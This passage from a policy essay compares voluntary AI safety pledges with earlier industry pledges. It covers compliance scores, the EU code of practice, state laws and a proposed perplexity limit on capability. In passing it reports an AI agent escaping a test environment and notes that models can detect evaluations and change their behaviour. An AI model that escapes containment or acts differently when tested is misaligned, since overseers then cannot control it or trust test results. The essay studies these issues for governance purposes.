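| Protect unreleased model weights | Fairly specific | 17% |
| Share information with governments | Vague | 12.5% |
| Help citizens understand AI | Vague | 0% |

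The low score for rewarding outsiders fits the prediction least well. A company that offers such rewards has every reason to advertise them, yet eight of the 16 scored zero. The promises with perfect scores were also all easy to keep. Describing a model's abilities helps to sell it, and every company met the promise about a forum by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

Model weights are a special case, because a company that published its defences in detail could help a thief. Eleven companies scored zero. (The study's results section gives an average of 22.9 per cent instead of 17, but that can't be right if eleven companies scored nothing and none of the others scored above two thirds.)

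Wang and colleagues also scored vague promises generously. For the White House commitment to "protecting children", which gave no further detail, they awarded a point for any constructive step. Meta earned the point for working with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. This narrows any gap in scores between vague and precise promises, so the study is a weak test of whether precision matters.

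The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0 per cent, against 44.6 for the eight that signed in September. Similarly, early joiners of the American utilities' climate programme were found to have done more than late ones. But six of the seven early signatories also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, and they had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 per cent, the same as Palantir and Stability AI, which signed later. Large developers with safety teams and a habit of publishing would probably have scored highest regardless of when they signed.

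The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework before the summit in France is a clearer test because it had a deadline. About ten of the 16 original signatories had published something by early 2025, including a draft from xAI, which then missed its own deadline for the final version by three months. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March, weeks before publishing the model's safety report, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Most signatories kept the promise, and outsiders could name those that were late, which they could not do with a promise to "advance privacy". Precise commitments may therefore be more useful for exposing breaches than for preventing them.

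### Safety frameworks under a weaker threat

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that was meant to follow the White House pledges, but nobody cancelled the pledges. If companies do less to keep their promises when a law becomes unlikely, compliance should have weakened from then on.

Some AI companies have loosened their safety commitments, citing what competitors might do. In April 2025 OpenAI said in a revised safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards, arguing that stopping would achieve little if other developers carried on.

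The timing fits the prediction, but both companies said they were worried about rivals that would not bear the same burdens, which points to free riding. The two explanations are related, since a company that expected a law to bind its rivals would worry less about them. It is also unclear how far the threat of legislation had receded. The US Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to reject a ban on state AI laws, and California passed an AI law two months later.

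Companies then promised more in an accord on "Super Intelligence", which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. It committed the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies at the meeting as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. For now they create no legal duties, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

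Two months later Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It now also waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, connects the debate to the November elections, after which Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. They have promised to make AI a priority, though one of the academics Stanton interviewed expects the president to veto whatever they pass.

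Accidents explain the return of stronger promises at least as well as a renewed threat of legislation does. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, before the election, because an AI agent had escaped from a test environment. The theory that companies promise more when they expect a law also becomes untestable if the strength of their promises is the only evidence of what they expect. A fair test would need a separate measure of how likely companies thought a law was, and none seems to exist.

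### Refusing, trimming and staying on the list

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can use the code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, so it is co-regulation in the narrow sense, like the later versions of the disinformation code. Meta publicly refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code.

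xAI behaved much as the platforms had when they trimmed their disinformation commitments. Meta's open refusal fits the precedents less well, but refusing at the start is easier than leaving, because nobody can accuse the company of going back on its word. Meta also did not escape the law. It has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, as X has to under the DSA.

No company seems to have resigned from the White House commitments, and signatories seem to have little reason to. The pledge has no monitor, no membership fee and no procedure for expulsion, so a company that documented four of the 30 indicators has the same status as one that documented 25. Inflection stayed on the list even after it lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024 and turned to other business. A list of members may include companies to which the promises hardly apply any more,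 as with the advertising networks after the dot-com crash.

### What legislators copied

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

| Subject of the promise | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for the most capable models |
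|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one and follow it | Same | Documents for regulators |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Protecting model weights | Describe the measures | Same | Provide adequate protection |
| Keeping risk below a limit | The company sets its own | Same | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
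| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two American laws support the prediction that legislators copy procedures first, and their history is stronger evidence for it than their text. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. New York's governor negotiated the removal of that clause and brought the bill close to California's law. The final laws in both states kept a duty to publish but left out the proposed safety requirements.

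The EU AI Act is the exception because it requires developers to reduce risk and protect their models, including the weights. Wang and colleagues found the least evidence that companies were keeping their commitments on weight security. But the Act leaves much of the detail to the code of practice, so the procedures matter under the Act too.

Under SB 53, unlike under the pledges, a company can be fined for breaking its own published framework. As in the FTC's privacy cases, though, a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. California limits this by requiring companies to publish and justify any major change within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. Lawfare notes that both state laws exempt companies with under $500 million in annual revenue, though start-ups dispute that this spares them the burden. The fine is small even for a company just above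 that line, for which $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

Anthropic, one of the leading signatories, supports the state laws but argues in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs and said governments should block models that fail safety tests, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, outside evaluators inside each company, a limit on AI systems improving themselves, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry.

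Technology companies have asked for laws before, but usually to replace stricter ones. In Anthropic's favour, it opposes a federal law that would override state laws unless that law is at least as strong as its own proposal. But Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slowing it down, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei himself says nobody should rely on self-regulation, because "all it takes is the defection of one company".

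### Where AI differs

That remark points to the largest difference from the earlier pledges, which is that so few companies build the most capable models. This should make free riding easier to prevent, but it also makes each defection matter more. When one marketplace in ten ignores a safety pledge, shoppers on the other nine still benefit, but if one AI developer in six ignores a limit on dangerous capabilities, the other five may have achieved very little and may have lost customers.

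The worst harms AI might cause are also ones that nobody has observed yet. Testers could count hateful posts and laboratories could examine toys, but a year without a catastrophe is little evidence of whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. The closest thing to an outcome measure is a record of near misses, such as the escape that made OpenAI pause. The incident reports that the new laws require are therefore more useful than they might seem, if companies notice and disclose the incidents.

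Testing is less transparent as well. Developers do much of it in private, before release, and the models can interfere with the result. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that disclosure can fix ordinary commercial secrecy but works less well when a model can detect an evaluation and change its behaviour. Platforms could sometimes recognise the hate speech tests, and testers avoided this by running unannounced ones. An AI test that looks exactly like normal use is much harder to build. Rost compared only six arrangements and was the only rater. He also acknowledges that the voluntary commitments may look weak because companies designed them that way, not because the models are so capable.

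The wording of commitments also becomes outdated as the technology advances. The July 2023 version of the White House pledge covered models more powerful than any then released, and named GPT-4, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of existing models. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model, so the same promise applied to different models depending on when a company signed.

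Laws have a similar problem. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that a developer can add capability after training by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. A result that would take 10²⁶ training operations in one design might take 10²⁴ in another that does more computing when someone uses it, and the second model would fall below the threshold. A threshold like this can go out of date as AI methods change, unlike a two-day deadline for removing a dangerous toy.

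Finally, the government that asks for AI pledges also buys AI. In principle this gives it leverage to hold companies to good practices, as American agencies did when they required software suppliers to attest to secure practices. It can also use that leverage to press a company to drop its own limits on how its AI is used. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. None of the governments behind the eight earlier arrangements seems to have punished a company for making stricter commitments than the government wanted.

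### A limit on how capable AI may become

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a much more demanding commitment in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. This is an industry proposal and not yet a government-brokered pledge. Governments may have to be involved, though, if only because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

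Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. For a passage of N pieces, where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces that actually came next,

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. It is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid developers to go below a certain value. (Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, and call it loss.)

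The proposal compares well with most of the precedents on precision. A number is easier to check than a promise to be responsible. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also consider it harder to manipulate than a company's written argument that its model is safe. But the precedents also show how a company can meet a numerical target without achieving its purpose. For example, a marketplace could remove every reported toy within two days and keep selling similar ones.

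Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to work on shared measures but raised a related concern, that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers measure perplexity after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It therefore doesn't measure what the model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and carry out tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises Anthropic's worry that a limit would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Lorica also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning.

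Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much this matters, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast (plausibly 35 to 75 per cent as fast) as among the best models overall. If that applied to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies exactly to those companies, and it could well be too low, since companies under a limit would move their best researchers to methods the limit didn't cover.

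A company could also manipulate the test outright. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any word containing that letter, so a single such word in the test would make its perplexity infinite, and the model would appear far from the limit. An auditor would catch that trick, but subtler ones would be harder to spot, and companies could disagree in good faith about whether a new training method counted as cheating. Larsen and colleagues therefore want technical auditors who can read the training code and data. They still favour the proposal as a starting point for others to improve.

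Signatories of the EU disinformation code promised a common measure within nine months, then could not agree on one because their data were not comparable. AI developers may face the same problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who first suggested perplexity, lists comparing companies as one of its difficulties. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test. If so, developers should agree on the test and on who runs it before they argue about the limit.

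Most of the other missing parts are familiar from the precedents. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. If the pledge follows the precedents, publishing perplexity scores will be the easiest part for companies to accept and for legislators to copy. Publishing the scores would be useful, particularly if companies also published how much reinforcement learning they did and let outsiders test the finished models, but it would not slow any company down.

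Unusually, the first company to break the commitment would also gain more the longer everyone had kept it. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment gains little by going back on its promise, but a developer under a limit on perplexity can keep discovering better training methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang, and warn that a company that broke the limit could use it to catch up very quickly with where it would have been without the limit.
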